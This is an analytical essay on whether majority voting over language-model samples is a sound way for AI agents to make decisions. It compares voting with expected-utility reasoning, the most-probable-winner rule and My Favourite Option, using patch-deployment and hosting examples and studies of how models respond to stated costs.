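Some changes to the payoffs don't affect which action an expected-utility calculation selects, either. Doubling every number in the table or adding 5 to each changes only the unit or the zero point. The differences between actions still compare in the same way, so the staged rollout still ranks first. But no change to the payoffs affects the vote, even one that reverses every sign and so makes outages desirable.

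Ignoring the stakes matters most when an agent uses the same code for many kinds of decision. Such an agent requires the same majority to delete a database as to rename a file, and nothing in the code marks the deletion as more dangerous.

### The case for ignoring stakes

The same literature on moral uncertainty includes a serious defence of rules that ignore stakes. In 2014 Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, a rule under which people act on whichever moral theory they find most credible. The usual objection is that much more may be at stake according to a less credible theory. Suppose one option is worth 5 on the slightly likelier theory and 1 on its rival, while another option is worth 4 on both. Choosing the second option loses one unit according to the likelier theory, while choosing the first loses three according to its rival, so it seems that we should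 follow the rival.

Comparing how much is at stake on different moral theories requires a common unit, and *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) explains why there may not be one. Moral theories typically don't state how their values convert into those of other theories, a problem Gustafsson compares to finding an exchange rate between two currencies. For example, total utilitarianism adds up everyone's well-being, while average utilitarianism divides that total by the number of people. If one unit of average well-being counts the same as one unit of total well-being, the average view will have almost no influence on most choices, and any other rate looks arbitrary. Without a rate, it makes no sense to claim that more is at stake on one theory than on the other, so the objection that voting ignores the stakes fails.

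Some samples might judge a patch by the downtime it could cause and others by the risk to customers' data. An advantage of voting is that we can count their verdicts without deciding how many minutes of downtime are as bad as one leaked record.

This defence does not apply to the patch case, because all six payoffs belong to one company and are on one scale, and the uncertainty is about the patch. MacAskill and Ord reply that some comparisons are easy even between moral theories. For example, utilitarianism and a variant that counts everyone's well-being except Richard Nixon's agree on the value of every other person's well-being, so they already share a scale. MacAskill and Ord accept that total and average utilitarianism may have no common scale, and they recommend maximising expected choice-worthiness only where one exists.

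Gustafsson has since rejected the rule he helped defend, using an argument that needs no common scale. Suppose you find two theories equally credible and know that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 60%, but not which one. You will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory that gained support and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If you follow a rule that ignores stakes, you will choose the bold option whichever theory gains support.

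Now assume that one of the theories, $T_1$, is true. The new argument will then favour it with probability 0.6, so the expected value of always being bold is

$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$$

Always playing safe is worth 4, whichever of the two theories is true. By each theory's own measure, the bold plan is worse than the safe one, but the rule still requires the bold plan. Gustafsson shows that My Favourite Option and several related rules fail in the same way.

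The stakes in this example depend on the news, which may seem odd, but he also gives a longer version in which they don't. One could also try to avoid the problem by settling on the safe plan in advance and sticking to it. He answers that this would mean ignoring new moral evidence, and that there is no good reason to favor one's judgment at the time of planning over one's later judgment. The argument doesn't apply to a single choice between theories that have no common scale. Following the likelier theory may be the best anyone can do there, but software that votes thousands of times a day is rarely in that position.

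The other advantage of ignoring stakes is that it protects against extreme estimates, a problem MacAskill and Ord call fanaticism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but he gives 1% credence to an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. Any fraction of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so maximizing expected value would require him to let ten people die. Doug should also give some credence to a view on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected value of minus infinity, so comparing them can't determine what he should do.

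Language models can produce the same problem with finite numbers. Suppose the program asks every sample to estimate the payoffs and then averages the estimates. If 39 samples put the gain from deploying a sound patch at 1 and one puts it at 10,000, the average is about 251. The expected utility of deploying then rises from −6.35 to about 156, so one bad sample reverses the decision the other 39 would have produced. In a vote, that sample could at most have changed the count from 26–14 to 27–13.

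MacAskill and Ord answer that fanaticism is not special to moral uncertainty. Someone deciding whether to go to church faces it too, if there is any chance of an infinitely good heaven. They don't think anyone has a wholly satisfactory solution, and claim only that whatever solves the problem for ordinary facts will also solve it for moral theories. That is a fair reply to a critic who objects to expected value only when the uncertainty is moral, but it doesn't help an engineer much. In the patch case, the company has a simpler option. It can write down the payoffs itself, once, and use the samples only to judge whether the patch is sound. If the samples have to supply the payoffs, the company can use the median of the 40 estimates, which is still 1.

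A rule that prevents any single extreme estimate from swaying the result can also suppress a correct one. If only one sample in 40 accounts for the fact that the patch deletes the backups, its estimate will not sway the result.

Finally, the vote has the advantage of being easy to carry out. Feldman argues that nobody can calculate expected utility. More than 24,000 drugs were available for prescription in the United States when he checked, so a real doctor in Jill's position has millions of alternatives, counting doses and combinations. Each alternative has thousands of possible outcomes, and every outcome needs a value and a probability. Counting votes requires none of this. It doesn't even require a list of actions, because the samples supply them, but this also means the hedge can be left out.

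Feldman criticizes a moral theory that counts every consequence until the end of time. A company choosing between three actions needs far less information, and a rough comparison is often enough. At a probability of 0.65, deploying beats holding only if the loss from a faulty patch is less than 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, times the gain from a sound one. Deploying is therefore a mistake whether the true ratio is 20 or 50, and the company doesn't need to know which. The case for the staged rollout is more sensitive to the estimates. If the loss from a faulty patch during the rollout were 1.5 instead of 1, the rollout's expected utility would drop to −0.005 and holding would be slightly better, so that loss is the figure to estimate carefully.

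## Is the problem solved if every sample weighs the stakes itself?

The company could put its payoff table in the prompt and ask for an action. In each sample, the model would then estimate the chance of a fault, work out the expected utility of deploying, holding and starting a staged rollout, and name the best of the three. The program would still only count votes, but the votes would already reflect the stakes.

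Having every sample weigh the stakes itself is the strongest defence of majority voting as a decision rule, because it answers both complaints about the patch case. A sample that gives the patch a 65% chance of being sound would now choose the staged rollout, so the hedge can win votes. If a faulty patch would also destroy the backups, the prompt would include that loss, and hardly any sample should choose to deploy. According to this defence, any remaining disagreement is noise from random sampling, which voting is good at removing.

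### When the vote only removes noise

The defence is right if all the samples use the company's utility function and their estimates of the chance of a fault differ only by small errors around a common value. Suppose every estimate is between 0.30 and 0.40. On the company's payoffs, the staged rollout is the best action for any chance between 1/96 and 4/9, so the vote is unanimous. If the common value is close to one of those thresholds, the samples will split, but choosing the wrong action then loses little expected utility because the two actions are almost equally good.

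Errors can also enter after the belief, in the choice itself. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, models this with a softmax rule, the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities:

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, EU(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\alpha\, EU(b))}$$

$\alpha$ is the chooser's sensitivity to expected utility. At $\alpha = 0$ the choice is random, and at large $\alpha$ the chooser picks the best action nearly every time. With the earlier expected utilities of −6.35 for deploying, 0 for holding and 0.17 for the staged rollout, a chooser with $\alpha = 1$ picks the staged rollout 54% of the time, holding 46% and deploying less than 0.1%. At $\alpha = 10$ it picks the staged rollout 85% of the time. This is one of the equal-noise models described earlier, so for any positive $\alpha$ the vote converges to the best action as the number of samples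 grows. A small vote can still make mistakes, but they are mostly confusions between holding and the staged rollout, whose expected utilities differ by only 0.17.

Majority voting does not correct every kind of noise. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) define a broad family of near-rational choosers that includes the softmax rule and an agent that trades off expected utility against staying close to a default policy. They note that many post-training methods for language models involve this trade-off. If the agent weighs both aims equally, $P(a)$ is proportional to the default probability of $a$ times $\exp(EU(a))$. Suppose the model's default is to hold 60% of the time, start a staged rollout 30% of the time and deploy 10% of the time. With the same payoffs and belief as before, it now holds 63% of the time. The default therefore makes the vote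 settle on holding, even though the samples agree about the facts and the stakes.

### The vote follows the median belief

The more basic gap appears when the samples don't share a belief. Leave the staged rollout aside again and write $q$ for the chance of a fault. Deploying is then worth $1 - 21q$, and the earlier threshold of 20/21 means that it is right only if $q$ is below 1/21, or about 0.048. Five samples each apply this threshold correctly:

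| Number of samples | Chance of a fault | Expected utility of deploying | Action named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.79 | Deploy |
| 2 | 0.4 | −7.4 | Hold |

The vote is 3 to 2 for deploying. If the program averaged the beliefs first, it would get $(3 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 0.4)/5 = 0.166$, more than three times the threshold. At that probability, deploying is worth −2.49, so the agent should hold.

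This happens because a majority vote over threshold decisions is the same as applying the threshold to the median belief. With an odd number of samples, more than half answer "deploy" exactly when the median estimate of $q$ is below 1/21. Pooling leads to the mean because $1 - 21q$ is linear in $q$, so the average of the samples' expected utilities equals the expected utility at their average belief. In the example, $(3 \times 0.79 - 2 \times 7.4)/5$ also comes to −2.49.

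Each sample weighs the stakes correctly given its own belief, but the vote still ignores them, because the program then discards how much better each sample rated one option than the other. If three samples rate deploying slightly better than holding and two rate it far worse, deploying wins, and it would still win if those two had put the chance of a fault at 0.99. *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019), which is about combining the verdicts of several agents, describes rules that count the agents whose likelihood for a claim reaches a threshold and rules that also use the likelihoods themselves.

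In a large vote, the result can differ sharply from a decision based on the mean probability. If just over half the samples give a probability of a fault just under 1/21 and the rest give 1, the vote is to deploy. The mean is about 11/21, or 52%, so deploying has an expected value of about −10. The opposite mistake is largest when just over half the samples give a probability just above 1/21 and the rest give 0. The vote is then to hold, although the mean is only about 1/42, and the company forgoes an expected gain of about 0.5. When one error is much worse than the other, the vote's worst possible mistake is to take a risk that should have been avoided.

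Deploying would still win 3 to 2 if the staged rollout were restored as an option. The two samples that put the risk at 0.4 would vote for the staged rollout, since 0.4 is below the threshold of 4/9. The other three would vote to deploy, because on their estimates deploying is worth 0.79 and the staged rollout 0.782. That is a margin of 0.008, while the two samples voting for the staged rollout favor it by 7.48. The staged rollout would lose the vote even though it is worth 0.50 at the mean belief, the most of any action.

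With three actions, a plurality vote may not even pick the median answer. If 16 samples are for deploying, 10 for a staged rollout and 14 for holding, the median answer is a staged rollout, but the program deploys.

One possible repair is to give the samples a different threshold. *Keep Ballots Secret* (2012) derives the best threshold for each member of a team that decides by vote. It depends on how bad each of the two errors would be, the number of votes needed, and the other members' error rates, so the right threshold for someone deciding alone is not, in general, the right one for a team member. The formula doesn't carry over directly to 40 samples of one prompt, because the team members each have their own evidence, while the samples all start from the same text.

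### When the median is better, and when the mean is

The choice between them depends on why the samples disagree. Suppose the two high estimates come from chains of reasoning that account for the fact that the patch locks the customer database, while the other three leave it out. The program can't tell which chains are right. If it gives each of the five an equal chance of being the one to trust, the probability of a fault is the mean of their estimates. The mean is the right summary whenever the spread reflects real uncertainty of this kind.

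If both samples meant 0.4% but left out the percent sign, the intended estimates are 0.01 and 0.004, and deploying is right. The median gives that answer even if nobody notices the error, just as it kept one extreme payoff estimate from determining the result.

The median also does better when the errors are lopsided. Estimates of a small probability can be far too high but only slightly too low, since they can't go below zero. Suppose a model's underlying estimate is 0.02 and its samples are sometimes off by a factor of ten either way, giving 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2. The median is 0.02, which is low enough to deploy, but the mean is 0.074, which would lead to a hold.

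If the samples had independent evidence, neither summary would be adequate. Three separate tests that each make a fault less likely should together make its probability lower than any one of them would alone, but an average can't be lower than its lowest entry.

The five samples in the example form two tight clusters far apart, which don't look like small errors around a common belief, so the defence's condition fails. Someone could read the two dissenting chains to find out whether they contain a warning or a slip. Until then, the mean is the safer guide, because deploying against a real warning loses 2.49 in expectation, while holding over a missing percent sign forgoes about 0.84.

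### Do models follow the costs in the prompt?

The argument so far assumes that each sample weighs the stakes correctly. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency triage, provides the best evidence that capable models can do this. The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in separate queries, whether to send the patient to an emergency department. The decision prompts described a missed emergency as anywhere from 100 times less serious to 100 times more serious than an unnecessary referral, in seven steps. If a missed emergency is ten times as serious, the model should refer any patient whose probability exceeds 1/11. The researchers ran 1,248 case descriptions through six models at three reasoning levels each and worked out which ratio of seriousness best explained each model's decisions.

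GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the stated cost ratios closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning barely responded to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always shifted in the right direction but by too little, especially at the extremes. When the prompt gave no costs, the implied ratio varied a good deal between models and reasoning levels, so a user who omits the costs gets a ratio that nobody chose.

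A muted response like Claude's matters for voting because every sample shares it. Suppose a model that reads "20 times as bad" behaves as if the ratio were 8, so it deploys at any risk below 1/9. If all its samples put the risk at 0.08, they will vote unanimously to deploy, even though deploying has an expected value of −0.68.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of medical diagnosis, found weaker control. It tested GPT-5 (at high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, and the prompt set a penalty for each kind of error and for deferring. The penalties implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the stated ones, but often stopped short or went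 too far. In a minority of settings, they moved the wrong way (12.5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning).

Results are worse still when models choose between answering a question and abstaining. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models still answered almost every question. With penalties of 10 or more, their decisions matched the best policy for their stated confidence in 12% to 62% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers applied the confidence threshold for each penalty themselves, GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the penalty, rose from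 −0.688 to −0.004, which shows that its stated confidence contained useful information that its decisions did not use.

In small models, the wording of the prompt can affect abstention far more than the stakes do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked them to abstain unless their probability of being correct exceeded a stated threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The rate was already above 90% and had little room to rise, but in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

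*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters whose abstentions depended on both its confidence and the threshold in its instructions.

 

In that paper's fitted model, one extra point of confidence offset about 1.49 points of threshold, whereas it would offset one point for a model that applied the rule exactly.

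Model size and reasoning explain part of the difference between these results, but probably not all of it. GPT-5-mini followed the cost ratios in triage when it could reason, yet on the exam its decisions matched its own confidence only 26% of the time under heavy penalties. The reason may be that the exam requires a model to judge its own answer, while the triage question is about a patient. Moon found a similar difference in Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. Both responded to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was correct, but hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers. If so, the defence is stronger when an agent asks about someone else's patch than when it asks about one it has just written.

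### Do choices follow the model's own probabilities?

A sample can also go wrong by acting against its own estimate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this with programming contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts, half of which it was able to complete. It estimated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. Llama, GPT and Claude models all came close to accepting only when their estimate was above a consistent threshold. Their mistakes came from inaccurate estimates. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made roughly no profit, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half the contracts.

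This supports the defence less than it seems to. The researchers fitted each threshold to the decisions afterwards, and a low threshold will fit any model that accepts nearly everything, whatever its probability estimates. The payoffs also never changed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the models would respond to different stakes.

The models' utilities can be partly inferred from their fitted thresholds. A chooser is indifferent at its threshold, so a model with no winnings yet that accepts only when its chance of success is above 70% satisfies $0.7\,u(1) + 0.3\,u(-1) = u(0)$. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $u(-1) = -2.33$, so losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one. Barkan and colleagues found this kind of risk aversion in every model, although the prompt told the models to maximise profit. Samples may therefore share a utility function that differs from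 the company's.

In the diagnosis experiments, stating the costs in the prompt still left many decisions inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues measured how often a model's decision was the best one given the probability it had stated separately and the costs that best explained its behaviour. With the costs in the prompt, this share was between 74% and 77% for all four models. When the prompt instead supplied the model's own probability, it rose to 100% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 95% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85% for Llama. These figures measure consistency with the fitted costs, so a model can score well while getting the company's costs wrong.

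One finding favours counting actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true diagnosis from a model's stated probability, then from the probability and the model's action together. If the probability captured everything the model had taken from the case, adding the action would not improve the prediction. Adding it reduced the prediction error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other three models, although the margin of error included zero for two of those three. A program that collects only probabilities may therefore lose some information that a vote would use.

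Putting costs and evidence in one prompt also risks letting the costs change the model's belief. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in six small Gemma and Qwen models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They took 200 cases from 20 areas, such as student dropout and equipment failure, and combined each with five pairs of error costs and eight ways of describing the decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, adding payoffs moved their stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what sampling noise would explain. The threshold for the patch is 0.048, so a shift of that size could easily change the decision. A vote won't correct the shift if all the samples move in the same direction.

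When the same models decided without reasoning first, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. When the three most capable models reasoned before deciding, this fell to between 5% and 8%. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own beliefs paired with the action that maximised expected utility. After this training, those three models misapplied the payoffs less than 2% of the time when they wrote out their reasoning on familiar descriptions of the decision. The improvement carried over to new subject areas, but much less well to new kinds of payoff description, where some models did worse than before training.

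Sampling temperature can also affect sensitivity. Helzner estimated $\alpha$ for two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. On gambles with coloured balls in urns, GPT-4o's sensitivity fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5. It also fell when the task was to choose which insurance claims to investigate. Claude showed no clear pattern, but on the insurance task the experiment could not have reliably detected an effect as large as GPT-4o's. For a model like GPT-4o, then, the randomness that makes voting possible also adds some of the noise that voting is meant to remove. Lowering the temperature would remove part of that noise without a vote.

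Better coherence would make each sample more reliable, but the vote would still follow the median rather than the mean, and it could even move in the wrong direction. Suppose that each of the five samples from earlier follows the softmax rule with $\alpha = 1$. A sample that values deploying at 0.79 chooses it 69% of the time, and one that values it at −7.4 almost never does. If three fifths of all samples assign the first value and two fifths the second, deploying gets about 41% of the votes and the agent holds, which is also the better option by the mean. At $\alpha = 10$, the samples that favor deploying choose it nearly every time, so deploying gets 60% of the votes and the agent deploys. The vote share of noisy samples partly reflects the size of the stakes, because a narrow preference produces a divided vote and a strong one does not. With perfectly coherent samples, the vote share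 reflects only how many samples favor each option.

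## Does any theory of rational choice recommend the most frequent choice?

A defender of voting could accept all this and ask why the size of a preference should matter. Perhaps choosing whatever comes out best most often is a sound principle, and expected utility is only one standard among several. Two rules in the literature work almost the same way as voting. One is the preference for the most probable winner, from economics, and the other is My Favourite Option, which MacAskill and Ord reject partly because it can't hedge.

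### The preference for the most probable winner

Economists treat a risky option as a lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Someone with a preference for the most probable winner picks whichever of two lotteries is more likely to turn out better. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, gives the definition, where $\succ$ stands for strict preference:

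$$L_1 \succ L_2 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \Pr(L_1 \text{ does better}) > \Pr(L_2 \text{ does better})$$

In the patch case, deploying does better than holding if the patch is sound, which has a probability of 0.65, so this person deploys no matter how bad a faulty patch would be.

The rule has a foundation in axioms, which are general conditions that a person's preferences might satisfy. In the working paper that preceded the article, Blavatskyy proves that a person follows the rule exactly when five axioms hold:

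- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or is indifferent.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some random mix of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- First-order stochastic dominance: the person prefers a lottery that is at least as likely as its rival to reach every level of outcome, and more likely to reach some level.
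- Weak independence: suppose the person is indifferent between $L_1$ and $L_2$, and also between $M_1$ and $M_2$, and the two pairs differ by proportional shifts of probability. Then a mix of $L_1$ and $M_1$ is as good as a mix of $L_2$ and $M_2$ in the same ratio.
- Fanning-in: when the best outcome is almost certain, a tiny chance of missing it is about equally bad whatever happens instead. When the worst outcome is almost certain, a tiny chance of escaping it is about equally good whatever happens instead.

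Someone who maximises expected utility satisfies all of these except fanning-in. Blavatskyy concedes that fanning-in is arguably the least appealing of the five, and an example shows why. With the earlier values of 1 for an immediate fix, 0.8 for a late one and −20 for an outage, suppose option X leads to an outage with probability 0.001 and otherwise to an immediate fix. Option Y leads to a late fix with probability $y$ and otherwise to an immediate one. The two have the same expected utility when $0.2y = 21 \times 0.001$, which gives $y = 0.105$, so a 0.1% risk of an outage is as bad as a 10.5% risk of a late fix.

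Under the most-probable-winner rule, X loses whenever it leads to an outage, and Y loses whenever its fix is late and X's is not. The chances of losing are equal when $0.001 = 0.999y$, so $y$ is about 0.001001. The rule therefore counts a one-in-a-thousand risk of an outage as about as bad as a one-in-a-thousand risk of a delay. Anyone who thinks the stakes matter will reject the axiom here, so the axioms give them no independent reason to accept the rule.

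The same contrast appears in the mathematics. Expected utility gives each lottery a number of its own, but the most probable winner needs a function that compares two lotteries directly. Write $p_i$ for the probability of outcome $x_i$ in $L_1$ and $q_j$ for the probability of outcome $x_j$ in $L_2$. Then

$$L_1 \succ L_2 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, q_j\, \psi(x_i, x_j) > 0$$

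where $\psi(x_i, x_j)$ is the advantage of getting $x_i$ when the other lottery would have given $x_j$. Economists call this a skew-symmetric bilinear utility function. It is skew-symmetric because swapping the two lotteries reverses the sign, and bilinear because the total is linear in each lottery's probabilities.

Expected utility is the case in which $\psi(x, y) = u(x) - u(y)$. For the most probable winner, $\psi$ is 1 if $x$ is better than $y$, −1 if it is worse and 0 if the two are equal. When deploying is compared with holding, expected utility gives −6.35, which favors holding, and the most probable winner gives $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$, which favors deploying.

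Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, has the same form but gives a large difference more weight than the sum of the smaller differences that make it up. If $x$ is better than $y$ and $y$ is better than $z$, then $\psi(x,z)$ is greater than $\psi(x,y) + \psi(y,z)$. Under the most probable winner rule, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2, so the inequality is reversed. Blavatskyy therefore calls the rule a simplified mirror image of regret theory.

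### My Favourite Option

The rule My Favourite Option picks the option most likely to be permissible. MacAskill and Ord count an option as permissible according to a moral theory if the theory ranks no other option above it. The rule can be applied to a vote by treating each sample's way of judging the options as a theory and the share of samples that use it as the credence in that theory. If every sample names the option it rates highest, the option with the most votes is also the one most likely to be permissible.

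My Favourite Option has one clear advantage over following the single most credible theory. MacAskill and Ord imagine Tracy, who is almost sure that benefits to worse-off people count for more but doesn't know how much more. She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which gives those benefits no extra weight, and 1% in each of 98 theories that give them different amounts of extra weight. Under the version of My Favourite Theory that Gustafsson and Torpman defended, Tracy has to follow utilitarianism, although she is 98% sure that its verdict in this case is wrong. My Favourite Option adds up her credence in the 98 theories because they agree on this case, much as self-consistency adds up samples that reach the same answer by different reasoning.

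If there are two options and each sample gives one a higher rating than the other, the plurality vote, the most probable winner and My Favourite Option all select the same option. The last two rules select the option that is more likely to have the higher rating in a randomly chosen sample, and this is the option with more votes.

### Most often best, or better than each rival

With three options, the rules can disagree. In the earlier vote, 16 samples chose deploying, 14 chose holding and 10 chose the staged rollout. If the staged rollout is the second choice of every sample that named something else, it beats deploying by 24 to 16 and holding by 26 to 14. A rule that selects the option that beats each rival more often than not will then choose the staged rollout, while a rule that ranks options by how often they are best will choose deploying and put the staged rollout last.

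The statistician Colin Blyth drew attention to such conflicts in 1972. Cherry's *Apple Pie Paradox* works through one of Blyth's cases, in which a diner scores three kinds of pie from 1 to 6. Each pie's quality varies independently from day to day.

| Pie | Score and how often it occurs | Average score | Chance of being the best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 always | 3.00 | 28.6% |
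| Blueberry | 1 (51%) or 5 (49%) | 2.96 | 38.2% |
| Cherry | 2 (56%), 4 (22%) or 6 (22%) | 3.32 | 33.2% |

Apple wins both pairwise comparisons, beating blueberry 51% of the time and cherry 56% of the time. Yet it is the least likely to be the best of the three, because on most days at least one of the others is good. Blueberry is most often the best, and cherry has the highest average. Each pie is therefore the right choice under a different rule, and a diner who wants the most enjoyment over many lunches should order cherry.

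A plurality vote picks the option that is most often best, so it matches My Favourite Option for any number of options. Blavatskyy's axioms for the most probable winner cover only choices between two lotteries, and he leaves choices among more than two to later work. Those axioms therefore can't justify a program's vote over three or more actions.

Montes, Montes and De Baets (2018), in *Multivariate winning probabilities*, show when the distinction can be ignored. An option's winning probability is its chance of being the best on the list, with ties shared equally. If that probability is at least one half, the option also does at least as well as every rival in pairwise comparison. A winner with 60% of the votes therefore can't lose a pairwise comparison, though one with 38% might. Ranking options by winning probability can't produce a cycle on a fixed list, but the ranking can change when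 the list gets shorter, as when the restaurant runs out of cherry pie and apple overtakes blueberry.

### The money pump

Transitivity requires that someone who prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, call it perhaps the most fundamental axiom of choice. MacAskill and Ord show that My Favourite Option violates it in a case with three moral theories, and the same numbers also produce a violation in a vote.

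Suppose a company's agent can host the company's website with provider A, B or C. A fourth option, A′, is provider A on a worse contract. The agent draws 100 samples, which rate the providers from 1 to 4 on a common scale. Some samples put the most weight on price, others on speed and others on security.

| Provider | Price (33 samples) | Speed (33 samples) | Security (34 samples) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
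| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.68 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.32 |
| A′ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

The agent starts with A and receives three offers, one after another:

1. It can move from A to B. The speed and security samples rate B higher, so the agent moves by 67 votes to 33.
2. It can move from B to C. The price and speed samples rate C higher, so it moves by 66 to 34.
3. It can move from C to A′. The price and security samples rate A′ higher, so it moves by 67 to 33.

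The company now has A′, which is rated below the original A in all 100 samples. Philosophers call such a series a money pump, because someone could charge for each switch and then start again. The average rating fell at every step, although each switch won about two thirds of the votes. If the agent draws 100 fresh samples for each offer and the model keeps producing the three kinds in these proportions, the agent makes all three switches more than 99.8% of the time, so the result does not depend on unlucky sampling.

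The pump needs a series of offers, so it doesn't work on a program that votes once on a fixed list. If all four contracts are on the list, B gets 34 votes, A and C get 33 each, and A′ gets none. In general, no option can win a plurality vote if every sample rates another option on the list above it. A program that answers exam questions is therefore safe from the pump, but an agent that runs a company's servers for months may still be vulnerable, because it takes many votes and each one starts from the result of the last.

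Such an agent could also look ahead if it knew about all three offers. It would foresee that moving to C leads to A′, so it would treat the second offer as a choice between B and A′. Because 67 samples rate B higher, it would move to B and stay there, which at least avoids ending with an option that every sample rates below A. But this requires knowing the offers in advance and adding code to the scaffold to reason backwards from the last one, and counting the votes on each offer as it arrives involves neither.

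Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) list two further penalties for intransitive choice. First, preferences between pairs don't extend to larger sets. In the table, A beats C by 67 to 33, C beats B and B beats A, so the pairwise votes don't determine which of the three to choose. Second, whoever controls the order of comparison can control the result. Suppose a script compares two providers, then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, B wins the first comparison and then loses to C. In every order, the provider that enters last wins, so what looks like the model's choice may come from the order of a list in the code.

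Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, point out that one person who weighs several attributes of risky options can end up in such a cycle, just as an electorate can, and they conclude that intransitive choices can be justified. This conclusion is easiest to accept when the attributes have no common scale. But the samples here rate providers on one scale, and every switch made the company worse off on that scale.

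### Winning in five states out of six

Voting can also go wrong in a single choice between two options. Suppose there are six equally likely states, and two plans pay as follows:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Plan B | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

A pays 0.9 more than B in each of the first five states, or 4.5 more in total, and 5.1 less in the sixth. If each sample reasons as if one of the states were certain, with all six equally common, A gets about five sixths of the votes. But A's possible payoffs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each with probability 1/6, and B's are the same numbers with 0.1 added to each. B is at least as likely as A to reach any payoff the company hopes for. This is first-order stochastic dominance, and Montes and colleagues note that it implies at least as high an expected utility under every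 utility function that rises with the payoff, so the case against A doesn't depend on the company's attitude to risk.

This does not contradict Blavatskyy's axiom of stochastic dominance, because his rule compares independent lotteries, as if one roll of a die determined A's payoff and a separate roll determined B's. Of the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, A pays more in 15 and B in 21, so B is more likely to pay more.

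This holds in general because A and an independent copy of A are equally likely to come out ahead. Raising the copy's payoffs can turn its losses and ties into wins, but never the reverse, so the better lottery can't be the less probable winner. Montes and colleagues extend this result to more than two independent options, provided that no more than two ever tie for best. In that setting, an option that dominates all the others is also most often the best.

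A vote over samples usually doesn't have this protection, because each sample compares both actions in the same state. If a patch is faulty, it is faulty whether the agent deploys it or holds it back. A program could imitate independent lotteries by having some samples estimate plan A's payoff and others plan B's, then matching the estimates at random. B would then win about 58% of the matches. But a program with those estimates could average them instead of counting wins.

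The two plans also make a stronger money pump than the three providers did. Plan A is plan B with every payoff moved one state earlier, the first payoff moved to the last state, and 0.1 subtracted from each. Suppose a supplier repeatedly offers to change the agent's current plan in this way. Each new plan pays more in five of the six states, so about five sixths of the samples favour accepting. After six switches, every payoff is back in its original state but 0.6 lower. Requiring a larger majority does not reliably prevent this. A script that requires 30 votes out of 40 would accept most of these offers, and with 100 states instead of six, each new plan would get about 99% of the votes.

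### The rule as an account of human choice

People sometimes make the same mistake about dominance. Blavatskyy reviews a few experiments in which the outcomes of both lotteries depended on the same states, such as the colour of a marble. People often chose the dominated lottery when it seemed to pay at least as much in every state, but they almost always chose the dominant one when the dominance was easy to see.

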